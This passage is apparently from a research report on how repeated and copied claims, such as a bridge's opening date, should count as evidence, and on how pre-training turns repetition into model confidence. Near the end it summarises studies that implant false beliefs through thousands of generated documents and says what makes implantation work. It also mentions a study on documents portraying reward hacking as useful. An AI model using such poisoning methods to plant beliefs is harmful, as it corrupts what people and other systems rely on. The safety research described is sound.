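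Repeated releases of public evidence make a correct cascade more likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the chance that the thousandth person would be in a correct cascade when private signals are 75% reliable and equally reliable public signals appear at random. The chance was 0.81 with no public signals, 0.86 with an average of one per thousand people, and 0.98 with ten. But a weak public signal released before anyone has chosen can leave some people worse off, because it makes the early choices less informative.

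Sharing the reasons behind each conclusion prevents the problem more directly. If every historian printed the clue beside the year, even those who deferred to the majority would add evidence that later historians could use. A few misleading clues early on could still lead people to the wrong year for a while, but they would eventually correct the mistake as more clues accumulated.

Stating a degree of belief can help for a similar reason. Suppose a historian has a clue pointing to 1912 but still favours 1911. Writing just "1911" hides the clue completely, but readers can work it out from "57% for 1911". In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues examine what happens when people choose from a scale between 0 and 1. When signals were 70% reliable, increasing the number of available answers from three to five cut the typical error from 0.5 to below 0.2. Increasing it from two to three can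 make things worse, because everyone may settle on the noncommittal middle answer.

A crowd can also find the truth from choices alone if some private signals are strong enough. Smith and Sørensen (1996), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, proved that wrong herds can arise only when the strength of private signals has an upper limit. With a limit, the odds implied by earlier choices can become too lopsided for any private signal to overturn. Without a limit, there is always some chance that the next historian has evidence nearly as strong as an engineer's signed record and will contradict everybody. Long agreement is then real evidence, because a historian with such a record against the shared view would have broken from it.

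Even with that result, learning from choices may be extremely slow. If acquiring private signals takes even a little money or effort, people eventually stop acquiring them, however strong those signals might have been. The result also assumes that everyone wants the same thing. In the version published in 2000, Smith and Sørensen let preferences differ and found that people can stay permanently split between two actions. Nobody can then learn anything decisive from the history of choices, so a lasting disagreement can be as uninformative as a cascade.

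### What the choices leave out

A collection of documents resembles the historians' published years more than their clues, because many pages give a date without saying why the writer believed it. Writers also have a strong incentive to copy, since looking in an archive takes an afternoon and copying a year takes seconds. The thousand pages about the bridge might look the same whether they came from a thousand people who each had a clue and set it aside, or from one columnist and 999 people who had no clue of their own.

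Readers also can't count the people who decided not to repeat a claim. A writer who doubts the date, for example, may leave it out. Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck, in *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, studied a comparable situation in the laboratory. Participants saw how many people before them had invested, but not how many had declined, and they didn't know their own place in line. Some ignored their private signal and declined to invest, although the theory predicted that such cascades would not occur.

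Citations, where they exist, can show which earlier writers each writer saw, but not what a writer privately knew and left out. The perfectly rational reader of the thousand published years knew the order of publication, the reliability of the clues and the rule every historian followed, and still could not be right more than 75.3% of the time. The other 998 clues never affected what anyone wrote, so they can be recovered only by asking the historians or going back to the archives.

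## How much agreement among dependent sources is worth

Suppose ten reports say that the bridge opened in 1911. Each writer gets such dates right 70% of the time, and a reader starts out thinking 1911 and 1912 equally likely. If the reports are independent, each one multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, and together they give

(0.7 / 0.3)¹⁰ ≈ 4,784 to 1, which is a probability of 0.9998.

If the other nine writers copied the first, the probability that the claim is true is 0.70. The chance that it is wrong is then about 1,400 times larger than if all ten had written independently, though the reader may see the same ten sentences in both cases.

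Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the general formula for asking several AI models the same question. If *K* independent advisers are each right with probability *p*, their unanimous answer is right with probability 1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^K]. Advisers that tend to make the same mistakes will be unanimously wrong more often than this formula implies.

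Independent reporters often disagree. Ten of them, each 70% reliable, would be unanimous only 2.8% of the time, and about 85% of the time at least two would be on each side. Sasahara and colleagues call a shortage of disagreement a "dissent deficit" and count it as evidence of dependence, after allowing for easy questions and differences in accuracy.

Independent sources that disagree can justify more confidence than copies that all agree. If 14 independent reporters, each right 70% of the time, split 8 to 6, the six cancel out six of the eight. The remaining margin of two justifies 84.5% confidence in the majority's answer, compared with 70% for a thousand copies of one reporter's answer.

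### The effective number of sources

Most reports are only partly independent of one another. Two historians may have studied under the same teacher, or a journalist may check part of a story and take the rest on trust. One way to describe such cases is by the *effective number of sources*, the number of independent reports that would carry as much information as the dependent ones.

The arithmetic is easiest with numerical estimates. Suppose *m* people estimate the length of the bridge, and the reader averages their estimates. Their errors average out to zero and all have the same variance *v* (the average squared error). Every pair of errors has the same correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

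1. The variance of the sum of the errors is *mv*, plus *ρv* for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs.
2. Averaging divides the sum by *m* and so divides its variance by *m*². That leaves *v*[1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1)] / *m*.
3. The average of *n* independent estimates has variance *v*/*n*.
4. Setting the two equal gives the effective number, *n* = *m* / [1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1)].

With 100 estimates and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent estimates is 100/50.5, or about two. Another million estimates would barely change it, because it can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is two in this case.

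| Correlation between errors | 10 reports are worth | 100 reports are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Even weak dependence matters a lot when there are many reports. A correlation of 0.1 between two writers might be hard to notice, but a hundred writers correlated to that degree provide only about as much evidence as nine independent ones.

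The expression in the denominator comes from survey research. Leslie Kish used it in 1965 to calculate how much precision a survey loses by interviewing several people in the same neighborhood, who tend to resemble one another. Lynn and Gabler point out that the expression assumes the same number of interviews in every neighborhood. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied information sources in general. They concluded that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to fewer independent ones, and derived limits on how precise such a set can be.

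Bara shows that the formula is exact when the errors follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with equal variances and equal correlations. In that case, the average contains all the information in the reports about the length. With other kinds of error, the average can lose some of that information.

For claims like "the bridge opened in 1911", the formula can be quite far off. Suppose the errors of any two of our ten reports have a correlation of 0.5. The effective number is 1.8, and raising 0.7/0.3 to that power gives a probability of 0.82. But the correct figure depends on how the correlation came about:

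- Perhaps there is an even chance that all ten writers copied one columnist and an even chance that they all worked independently. Ten matching reports then justify only 0.71, because independent writers so rarely all agree that copying is much the likelier explanation.
- Perhaps each writer separately decided whether to copy the columnist, and did so with probability 0.71. Ten matching reports then justify 0.90, because some of the writers probably did their own work.

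In both cases each writer is right 70% of the time and each pair of writers has a correlation of 0.5. So knowing how reliable the reports are and how strongly each pair is correlated isn't enough to determine how much their agreement is worth.

### Many readings of one root

Bara's *shared-root model* gives the correlation a concrete meaning. Suppose our columnist's memory for dates is typically off by two years, and bad handwriting in the manuscript typically makes each reader misread the date by another two. A single reading is then off by about 2.8 years, the average of four by 2.2, and the average of a hundred by 2.01. More readings average out the handwriting errors, but every reader still relies on the same faulty memory. Averaging one reading from each of a hundred columnists with separate memories would reduce the error to 0.28 years.

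Write *σ*² for the variance of the root's error and *ν*² for the variance of each reading error. The precision of *m* readings (one divided by the variance) is

1 / (σ² + ν²/m),

which approaches a ceiling of 1/σ². The correlation *ρ* is σ²/(σ² + ν²), the share of a report's error variance that comes from the root. In the manuscript example it is one half, so a hundred readings are worth about two independent columns. An exact copy has no reading error of its own, so it adds nothing at all. Someone who goes back to the manuscript does add something, though the tenth reader adds much less than the second.

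Bara tested the statistical model on a small language model of Anthropic's Haiku class, which read short memos about the quarterly revenue of made-up companies. Each memo gave one figure directly, a second as a percentage of the first and a third as growth over the previous quarter, and the language model had to work out the total. The memos were typically off by 50 from the true revenue, which averaged 500. A statistical formula then combined the language model's estimates into a 95% interval. The share of these intervals that contain the true revenue is called their *coverage*, and it should be about 95% if the formula is well calibrated.

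The first experiment used one memo for each of 300 companies and increased the number of readings from 1 to 32. A formula that treated the readings as independent had coverage of 0.940 with one reading and 0.263 with 32. Its intervals kept shrinking while its estimates hardly improved, and with 32 readings its typical error was 5.5 times the error it implied. A formula that accounted for the shared memo kept coverage between 0.850 and 0.940.

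The second experiment always used 16 reports, which came from 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 different memos. With one memo, coverage was 0.400 for the formula that assumed independence and 0.860 for the one that accounted for the memos. The gap narrowed as the number of memos rose, and with 16 memos both formulas had a coverage of 0.927, so having many reports did no harm when each came from its own memo.

Even the better formula fell short of 95% coverage in the first experiment, and Bara traced most of the shortfall to the readers. They were all the same model, so they tended to get the same sums wrong. On a separate set of 100 companies, the correlation between their reading errors was 0.719. A formula that included this correlation had 94.0% to 95.3% coverage. Bara calls this result exploratory because the idea for the test came only after the simpler formula had failed.

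Under the effective-number formula, Bara's estimates imply that 32 readings would be worth about 2.8 independent reports if they shared only the memo's error. Because they also share reading errors, they are worth about 1.2. Having one model read a document repeatedly apparently provides almost no confirmation.

These results come from one small model and one kind of artificial memo, and they concern formulas for pooling reports rather than any confidence the model stated. The successful formulas also relied on being given which reports shared a memo. A reader usually has to guess this, and Bara proves that no rule based on the reports alone can be right about both copies and independent reports.

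### When nobody disagrees

A reader who finds ten pages for 1911 and none for 1912 may take the lack of disagreement as further support. Whether it is depends on another likelihood ratio:

P(no contrary report, if 1911 is right) / P(no contrary report, if 1911 is wrong).

Suppose there is a 60% chance that somebody has come across evidence against 1911 if that date is wrong, and a 10% chance if it is right, since someone may have found a misdated photograph. Let *r* be the probability that a person with such evidence publishes it. The ratio is then (1 − 0.1*r*) / (1 − 0.6*r*). The last entry in each row of the table is calculated from a starting probability of 0.70, which is what the single column justifies.

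| Chance that a contrary finding reaches print | Likelihood ratio of silence | Confidence in 1911 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.25 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 1.36 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 1.05 | 0.71 |
| 0% | 1 | 0.70 |

The absence of contrary findings is evidence only if people looked for them and were free to publish what they found. In the case of a small-town bridge, it seems more likely that nobody looked than that contrary findings were kept out of print.

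The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, cites figures that give an idea of how much this can vary. Mark Friedberg and colleagues found in 1999 that 38% of studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavorable conclusions when nonprofit organizations paid for them, and 5% when drug companies did. Suppose half of the drugs in each group deserved an unfavorable conclusion, and only those drugs ever got one. Then 76% of the bad drugs got one from nonprofit-funded studies and 10% from company-funded studies. The absence of an unfavorable conclusion would multiply the odds that a drug is good by about 4.2 in a nonprofit-funded study and by 1.1 in a company-funded one. (Companies may also have chosen to fund studies of their better drugs, in which case the comparison is unfair to them.)

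Selective publication also weakens the evidence from the reports that do appear. Suppose ten historians work independently and publish the date 1911. If four others found 1912 and did not publish, the margin is six and the reader should be 99.4% confident in 1911. If ten others found 1912 and did not publish, the evidence is evenly balanced and the reader should be only 50% confident, which is less than if all ten published reports had been copied from one columnist.

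### Whether followers count

Philosophers have argued about a version of the ten-report problem in which the reports are expert opinions. Goldman asks how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and whether to side with the larger group. One of his examples is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Adding followers seems to add no support, even though each is as reliable as the guru.

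Goldman supports this with Bayes' rule. Let X be the first expert, Y the second and H the claim they both accept. The likelihood ratio for their agreement has two factors:

[P(X accepts H, if H is true) / P(X accepts H, if H is false)] × [P(Y accepts H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y accepts H, if X does and H is false)].

The first factor is what X's opinion is worth alone, and the second is what Y's agreement adds. If Y follows X blindly, Y is certain to agree with X whether H is true or false, so the second factor is 1 and Y adds nothing. The factor is also 1 if Y goes along with X 80% of the time whether H is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*. Y adds support only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

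In *When experts disagree* (2007), Coady denies that Goldman's principle holds in general, argues that its proof needs an illegitimate assumption, and gives a qualified defense of siding with the majority of experts. Jennifer Lackey (2013) goes further, arguing that no notion of dependence makes the principle true for people who are equally well informed and equally rational. Both observe that followers often choose whom to follow, and that their choice can be informative.

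A follower who knows nothing about bridges can still add evidence for a column's claim about one by being more likely to repeat careful columnists. Suppose a column gives 1911 as the date of a bridge. Half of all columnists are careful and get dates right 90% of the time, while the other half are careless and get them right 50% of the time, so a column by an unknown columnist is right 70% of the time. Suppose also that the follower repeats careful columnists 80% of the time and careless ones 40% of the time. When this follower repeats the column, the probability that its writer is careful rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and confidence in 1911 rises from 0.70 to 0.77. Nine such followers, each judging the columnist separately, would raise it to nearly 0.90. More followers could not raise it above 0.90, because even careful columnists get 10% of dates wrong.

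The calculation assumes that the reader would also have noticed followers who chose not to repeat the column. A thousand copies are weak evidence for the column's claim if ten thousand other people considered repeating it and decided not to.

Lackey's other case is a follower who checks the answer before adopting it. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* discusses a student who copies a classmate's exam answer but has a 50% chance of catching any mistake in it. In the bridge example, such a check doubles the odds and raises confidence from 0.70 to 0.82. Barnett adds that the check is worth nothing if we know the student never changes an answer after checking it. The same would be true of a website that says it verifies its facts but has never corrected one.

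Goldman's formula is consistent with all of this. The follower who judges columnists repeats the column 66% of the time when it is right and 47% when it is wrong, so the second factor is above 1. Goldman also allows that Y may add support after hearing X's reasons, provided that Y looks for objections to them. So in these cases the two sides disagree about how many real followers resemble the guru's, which is an empirical question.

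The formula also deals with some cases that ordinary talk of copying gets wrong:

- Barnett imagines millions of people who tell the sex of a chicken by the same method, which is 90% reliable and which they never misapply. They may all have discovered the method separately. Their agreement still justifies only 90% confidence, because whenever the method fails they all fail together.
- A student rolls a die and copies a good classmate unless it comes up six, in which case the student writes the opposite. The student is right more often than not and nobody can predict the answer with certainty, but it adds nothing to the classmate's. Random typing errors in a copied document are similar.
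- A student asks three friends and adopts the majority's answer. If the friends work independently and are each right 70% of the time, the student is right 78% of the time, more often than any of them. Someone who already knows the three answers learns nothing from the fourth. An encyclopedia article could likewise be more reliable than each of its sources and still add nothing for a reader who has counted them all.

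The jurors in Dietrich and List's model are an especially useful test because they don't follow one another. Each juror interprets the shared evidence independently, and is more likely than not to interpret it as an ideal observer would. But that evidence is sometimes misleading, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Dietrich and List prove that as the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority verdict approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

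Suppose the jurors' shared evidence has a 90% probability of pointing to the right verdict, and each juror interprets it correctly 70% of the time. One juror reaches the right verdict 66% of the time, a majority of 11 jurors about 84% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 90% of the time. Adding more jurors then makes practically no difference. Earlier models, in which some jurors influenced others, usually found that dependence only slowed a jury's progress toward certainty. With shared evidence, the jury never reaches certainty. If a court required 95% certainty to convict, even a unanimous jury of a million might not be enough. Thinking for oneself therefore adds something, as Lackey argues, but it can't make up for a shortage of evidence.

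Dependence can occasionally make agreement stronger evidence. Barnett describes two contrarian students who are each right five times in six and never get the same question wrong. When they agree, they are certainly right. If their errors were independent, their agreement would justify 96% confidence. A more realistic pair would have complementary skills and almost never make mistakes in the same area, so their agreement would justify confidence between 96% and 100%.

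In *The Value of Independence between Experts*, Wright (2024) criticizes Finnur Dellsén's proof that agreement is more reliable in a group of experts who think more independently than in a group who think less independently. The proof assumes that both groups are equally likely to agree on a claim when it is true. A dependent group agrees more often overall, so under this assumption all of its extra agreement must be on false claims. If we instead assume that both groups are equally likely to agree on a claim when it is false, the dependent group's agreement is more reliable.

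Unanimous agreement in a dependent group can be weaker or stronger evidence than in an independent one. Suppose an independent group would unanimously accept a claim 40% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, so its agreement is four times as likely if the claim is true. For a dependent group, the figures might be 40% and 20%, a ratio of 2, or 80% and 10%, a ratio of 8. The ratio of 8 could arise if the experts pool their knowledge and rule out alternatives that none of them could have ruled out alone. Wright still thinks independent judgment is valuable, because groups with more critical viewpoints are less likely to accept a false claim. But that is a claim about how groups reason, and it doesn't follow from the mathematics of dependence.

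When two reports about the bridge are equally reliable, and equally correlated whichever year is right, any positive correlation between them, such as copying produces, makes their agreement weaker evidence than if they were independent.

### When the dependence is unknown

When the history of the sources is unknown, a reader has to make an assumption about it that the likelihood ratio doesn't supply. Goldman reports the philosopher John Pollock's suggestion that, without evidence to the contrary, we may treat experts' opinions as independent and so go by how many experts hold each view. Goldman disagrees, because people who work in the same field very often share influences.

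This choice makes a large difference in the example of the ten reports. Suppose the reader thinks there is some chance that all ten writers copied a single 70% reliable report, and that if they did not, they worked independently.

| Chance, before reading, that all ten copied one report | Confidence in 1911 after ten matching reports |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9998 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.990 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.92 |
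| 1 in 10 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.70 |

A 1% suspicion of copying lowers the reader's confidence in 1911 by nearly eight percentage points. Seeing all ten reports match should raise that suspicion to 26%, because copies always agree and independent reports seldom do. On these figures, Pollock's default is risky. To be 99% sure of 1911, the reader has to believe beforehand that the chance of wholesale copying is below about 1 in 1,000, which seems hard to justify for ten web pages on a small-town bridge.

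## What training does with repeated claims

Pre-training, which scores only next-token predictions, has no step at which a suspicion of copying could lower a model's confidence.

### Matching the frequency of a claim

Suppose a share *q* of the pages about the bridge continue "the bridge opened in" with 1911, and the rest with 1912. The model gives 1911 probability *p* and 1912 probability 1 − *p*.

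1. For each page, the model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the year on that page.
2. The average penalty over all the pages is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*).
3. The penalty is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when *q*/*p* = (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), or *p* = *q*.

So the model does best by *frequency matching*, which means giving each year a probability equal to that year's share of the pages. A copy adds the same term to the average as an original does.

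This is correct for predicting text, but anyone who treats a prediction about pages as a prediction about the bridge is double counting. A model may learn a lot about copying, since a phrase like "as the Gazette reported" helps predict what follows. But the penalty does not train it to use that knowledge to lower the probability of 1911.

The table compares the confidence that frequency matching produces with the confidence that the evidence supports. As before, the two years start out equally likely and each independent writer is right 70% of the time.

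| Pages for 1911 | Pages for 1912 | Frequency matching gives 1911 | The evidence justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, all from one column | none | 100% | 70% |
| 1,000, all from one column | 1 independent | 99.9% | 50% |
| 1,000, all from one column | 2 independent | 99.8% | 30% |
| 7 independent | 3 independent | 70% | 97% |

The last row shows that frequency matching can also make a model underconfident. When writers work independently, the share of pages with the right year stays near 70% as the number of writers grows, but the evidence for that year gets stronger.

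Real models only approximate this. Their probabilities depend on the preceding words, so a question worded like a local newspaper may get a different answer from one worded like an engineering report. A model may also fail to learn a date that appears on only one or two pages.

### Mixing true and false answers

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, measured what happens when a pre-trained model is trained further on more and more texts containing a false claim. They used four models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each of 52 subjects, they paired the right answer with a plausible wrong one, such as cheetah and tiger for the fastest animal. Both answers appeared in texts written as encyclopedia entries, news stories, forum posts, social media posts and academic prose. The researchers trained the models on mixtures with different shares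 of false texts, then sorted the models' answers to questions into correct, false and ambiguous.

| Share of texts with the false answer | False answers from the models |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | above 55%, and about 64% at the highest |

Ambiguous answers mostly stayed between 25% and 35%, so repetition moved the models from the right answer to the wrong one without making them more uncertain. This is clearest in the even mixture, where models trained on as many texts for the tiger as for the cheetah gave ambiguous answers about as often as models trained on nine cheetah texts for every tiger text.

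These ranges fit frequency matching fairly well. Excluding ambiguous answers, roughly 7–14% of answers are false when a tenth of the texts are false, and 36–51% when half are.

"Ambiguous" is an imperfect measure of doubt because it covers any answer that matches neither option, including garbled ones. The models' internal probabilities are more direct evidence. After training only on false texts, the last layer of the 3-billion-parameter model favored the first token of the false answer by average odds of about 1,500 to 1.

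The models usually kept their original preference for a long stretch of training, then switched within a short one. When they trained only on false texts, the first visible shift came after about 1,000 steps, or about a million tokens. The false texts were in English, and the models answered questions in Russian more ambiguously than questions in English, so doubt did appear where the repetition had less effect.

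All the false texts about a subject came from one wrong answer, which GPT-5 had proposed and the researchers had checked. In this report's terms, they were copies with a single root, and the models' answers followed the number of copies. But the extra training text contained only these facts, which makes it very unlike an ordinary corpus, and training on it damaged the models' commonsense reasoning. Changing a large model's answer could take a quite different amount of repetition.

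### Scattered errors and consistent errors

When a model matches the frequencies of claims in its training data, the truth can stand out despite many errors, because careful writers agree on it while careless ones make different mistakes. Copying weakens this effect by concentrating the errors on one wrong answer. Suppose half the pages give the correct year, 1911, and the other half are divided equally among ten wrong years. Each wrong year then gets 5%, and 1911 is by far the most likely answer. But if the writers of the wrong half all copied one column that gives 1912, the two years tie at 50%.

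Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training favors correct answers beyond this effect. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the corpus, the errors were random. In another, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as expanding *a*(*b* + *c*) as *ab* + *c*.

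To separate a real preference for truth from the effect of scattering, Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the wrong solutions that the error-generating program could produce. A model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure.

The models slightly favored correct solutions over random errors, but not over errors that followed a consistent false rule. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned the correct solution 59.0% of the probability. When the errors followed a false rule, models of four sizes assigned the correct solution between 43.5% and 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter, since shorter texts tend to be more probable. When the solutions were equally long, the range was 46.7% to 49.3%.

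The models also preferred the false solution more often when the false rule was more common. They preferred it in 72% of pairs when 60% of the texts followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. Random errors had less effect, even when they outnumbered correct solutions. With four different random errors for each correct solution, the models still gave the correct one 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% it would get if probability matched frequency.

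An earlier version of the paper made stronger claims, and Krestnikov has withdrawn three of them:

- **Models resist a falsehood more strongly when it takes longer to describe.** The main evidence was that models preferred the correct solution in 47% of pairs when there was one false rule and in 79% when there were two. On the new measure, the correct share was 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two. The jump had come from scattering the errors.
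- **Consistent errors beat the truth.** That was the effect of length.
- **Models of every size prefer the truth to random errors.** On the main corpus only the 86-million-parameter model did, although the measure underestimates the correct share in smaller models.

The title still refers to compression, but Krestnikov now treats it as a motivation for the experiments and not as a mechanism they demonstrated.

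The main result has an exception. One false rule changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct. Against that rule, the correct solution received 55.6% of the probability at 86 million parameters, so a consistent error can still be less probable than the correct answer. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

Later runs with models of up to 3 billion parameters suggest that the predictability of the errors matters. The correct share was about 55–57% when the errors were random and 43–45% when a digit in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared. The correct solution still had a higher probability than that wrong answer. The low share may partly reflect weaker arithmetic.

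These are toy experiments, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. The truth is also unusually easy to learn in mathematics, because a model can learn the correct rules from other problems and apply them to a new one. But it can't use the rest of the corpus to work out when a bridge opened. In a test closer to ordinary facts, Krestnikov trained models on equal amounts of original and altered Wikipedia paragraphs. The altered text replaced names consistently, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. The models preferred the original in only 46–49% of pairs.

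An echo chamber resembles the consistent condition. Its members make the same error and support it with the same claims, so each false statement makes the others easier to predict. A thousand people repeating one theory about the bridge would probably affect a model's answer more than a thousand people who each had a different theory.

### Which texts carry more weight

Copying would do less harm if models learned more from trustworthy documents than from others. They do seem to learn more from some kinds of text. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two conflicting sets of facts, each written five times in its own style. The model gave the newspaper version the higher probability 64% of the time against a novel and 61% against social media. It gave correctly spelled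 text the higher probability 60% of the time against poorly spelled text, and neither newspapers nor scientific reports had an advantage over the other.

Li and colleagues suspected that models learn these preferences from which kinds of text agree with the rest of the data. To test this, they attributed the conflicting facts to two groups of made-up newspapers and added plain biographies that supported one group or the other. With equal support, the model had no preference. As the support became more lopsided, the model came to favor the better-supported group, even for people the plain biographies did not mention. The researchers also reversed the preference for newspaper style over novel style by having nine plain biographies agree with the novel for each one that agreed with the newspaper.

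The supporting biographies were copies, since they only restated facts that the experimenters had generated, yet they made the model give more weight to the newspapers that agreed with them. In a real corpus where sources copy one another, a website that repeats a popular error agrees with many other pages. Training could teach the model to give more weight to that website's other claims too, and less to an archive that contradicts those pages.

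In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a similar effect with meaningless markers. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements about who each alias was. One string of six random characters marked the true statements and another marked the false ones. The model could learn which marker was reliable only from separate questions and answers about the same aliases. The researchers then trained it on statements about new aliases, without any questions, and it learned more from the statements with the reliable marker.

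The effect was small but clear, and larger models showed more of it. In one test, where the markers were right 95% of the time, the marker mattered more than whether a particular statement fitted the answers. The model could therefore accept a false claim because it had a usually reliable marker. In another test, the model learned better from statements with a new marker than from those with the reliable one, which the researchers could not explain. They used only toy data, and they warn that widespread conspiracy theories or misunderstandings could mislead a model by seeming to support one another.

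In both experiments, a text counts as reliable if it helps to predict other text. A much-copied column counts as highly reliable because it predicts all its copies.

Models learn something about truth beyond this, but the knowledge can be unstable. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested saved versions of Olmo 3 from different points in pre-training. They showed each version obvious claims labeled true or false, then asked it about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that relies on what sounds true does badly on these questions. Performance on them rose and fell sharply during pre-training, although results on standard tests stayed stable. So further training doesn't reliably teach a model to separate what is true from what merely sounds true.

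### Thousands of documents from one invention

Some researchers deliberately give models false beliefs, mostly for safety testing, by training them on documents that all derive from one source. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which a false claim was true. They had a language model turn it into 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then trained Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

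One false claim used in training was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The trained model used 450°F in indirectly related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. For most kinds of claim, models trained this way kept the false belief through a four-turn debate with a second model that pointed out contradictions. Telling them that their recent training had included something false, and that they should reason from first principles, weakened the belief only slightly.

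Slocum and colleagues varied the documents to find out what made this work:

- **Consistency and directness** helped most. Documents implanted a claim better when they stated it clearly and agreed with the original description.
- **Apparent credibility** hardly mattered. Results were about the same whether the documents named real institutions, invented ones or none.
- **Variety** made little difference to direct questions. Paraphrases of the original description worked about as well as documents of many kinds, but the varied documents were much better at getting the model to use the claim in other reasoning.
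- **Quantity** mattered up to a point. The belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each.

The result on credibility seems to conflict with the experiments on newspapers and markers. A likely reason is that nearly all the new documents about cakes agreed with one another, so the model had no disagreement to resolve. Slocum and colleagues also changed the names in the documents without giving those names a record of being right or wrong.

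The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text. What a model has learned elsewhere therefore gives it some protection against repeated falsehoods. It gives little protection against a wrong date for the bridge, because 1911 and 1912 fit equally well with everything else the model has learned.

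In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) looked for signs of disbelief inside models trained in this way, with 10,000 documents for each false claim. They translated the models' internal activity into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms came up often when the original model processed a false claim. In a model trained on documents about that claim, they came up no more often than for true facts, though the model still registered other false claims as false. The training also weakened the model's distinction between real and unreal people, places and things.

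A model that accepts a claim may still not behave as the claim suggests. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used about 56,000 documents to describe a world in which people regard reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, as useful for AI safety. This was meant to stop models that learn reward hacking from misbehaving more broadly, but it did not work.

### What removing duplicates fixes, and what it leaves

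Developers usually remove duplicates from a corpus before training. A program compares documents by the sequences of words they share, and keeps one from each group of identical or nearly identical documents.

Removing duplicates can make a large difference when the copying is verbatim. Suppose 600 newspapers reprint a story that says the bridge opened in 1911, while five historians, working independently, write that it opened in 1912. Frequency matching gives 1911 a probability of 99%. Removing the reprints leaves one page for 1911 and five for 1912, and the probability of 1911 falls to 17%. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that this removal is worthwhile, because exact repetition can also instil beliefs in models. For the more plausible claims, they could use far fewer different documents and show each one more often without weakening the belief.

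Removing duplicates leaves paraphrases in place. Suppose 600 of the thousand pages that trace back to the columnist are reprints and 400 are rewritten versions. Removing duplicates leaves 401 pages. If one independent historian of equal reliability gives 1912, the probability of 1911 under frequency matching falls only from 99.9% to 99.75%, although the evidence justifies 50%. The program would also keep most of the texts in the experiments on cheetahs and cakes, because they differ in wording and format even though they come from a single invention. It would probably also keep a sentence copied into an otherwise original article.

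Removing duplicates can also discard real evidence. If two engineers inspect the bridge separately and fill in the same standard form, their reports may be nearly identical, and the program may delete one. If a newspaper reprints a story with one digit of the year corrected, the program may delete the corrected version as a duplicate and keep the one with the error.

The program compares wording, but the weight a claim deserves depends on where it came from. To make the columnist's date count once, a developer would have to group pages by the source of their information and then reduce each group's weight in training. For the 400 rewritten pages, the developer would have to recognize that they share a source even though they may have hardly a phrase in common.

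## Whether copying can be detected from the text

To count the columnist only once, a developer has to work out which pages about the bridge derive from the column, often from the text of the pages alone. Bara gives a short proof that no rule can always get this right.

When two writers who are each right 70% of the time give the same answer, the right confidence in that answer is 0.700 if one copied the other and about 0.845 if they worked independently. Their pages look the same either way, so a rule based only on the text has to assign the same confidence in both cases. Because the two correct values are 0.145 apart, that confidence must be wrong by at least about 0.072 in one case. Choosing the confidence at random doesn't help, because the average error in one of the cases is still at least that large.

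With two reports, the unavoidable error is at most about 0.075, however reliable the writers are. With ten matching reports from writers who are 70% reliable, the right answer is 0.70 if the reports are copies of one another and 0.9998 if they are independent, so the unavoidable error is about 0.15 by the same argument.

Bara's proof shows that no rule works for every possible history of the pages if a reader knows only two answers to one question and how reliable the writers are. The proof doesn't rule out clues that make copying more or less likely in a particular case. Real pages contain several such clues, because they include other claims, misspellings, names and footnotes as well as the year.

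### Shared mistakes

A teacher who finds the same odd wrong answer in two exam papers has much more reason to suspect copying than one who finds the same right answer. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) turns this idea into a method for detecting copying between databases that contain conflicting facts.

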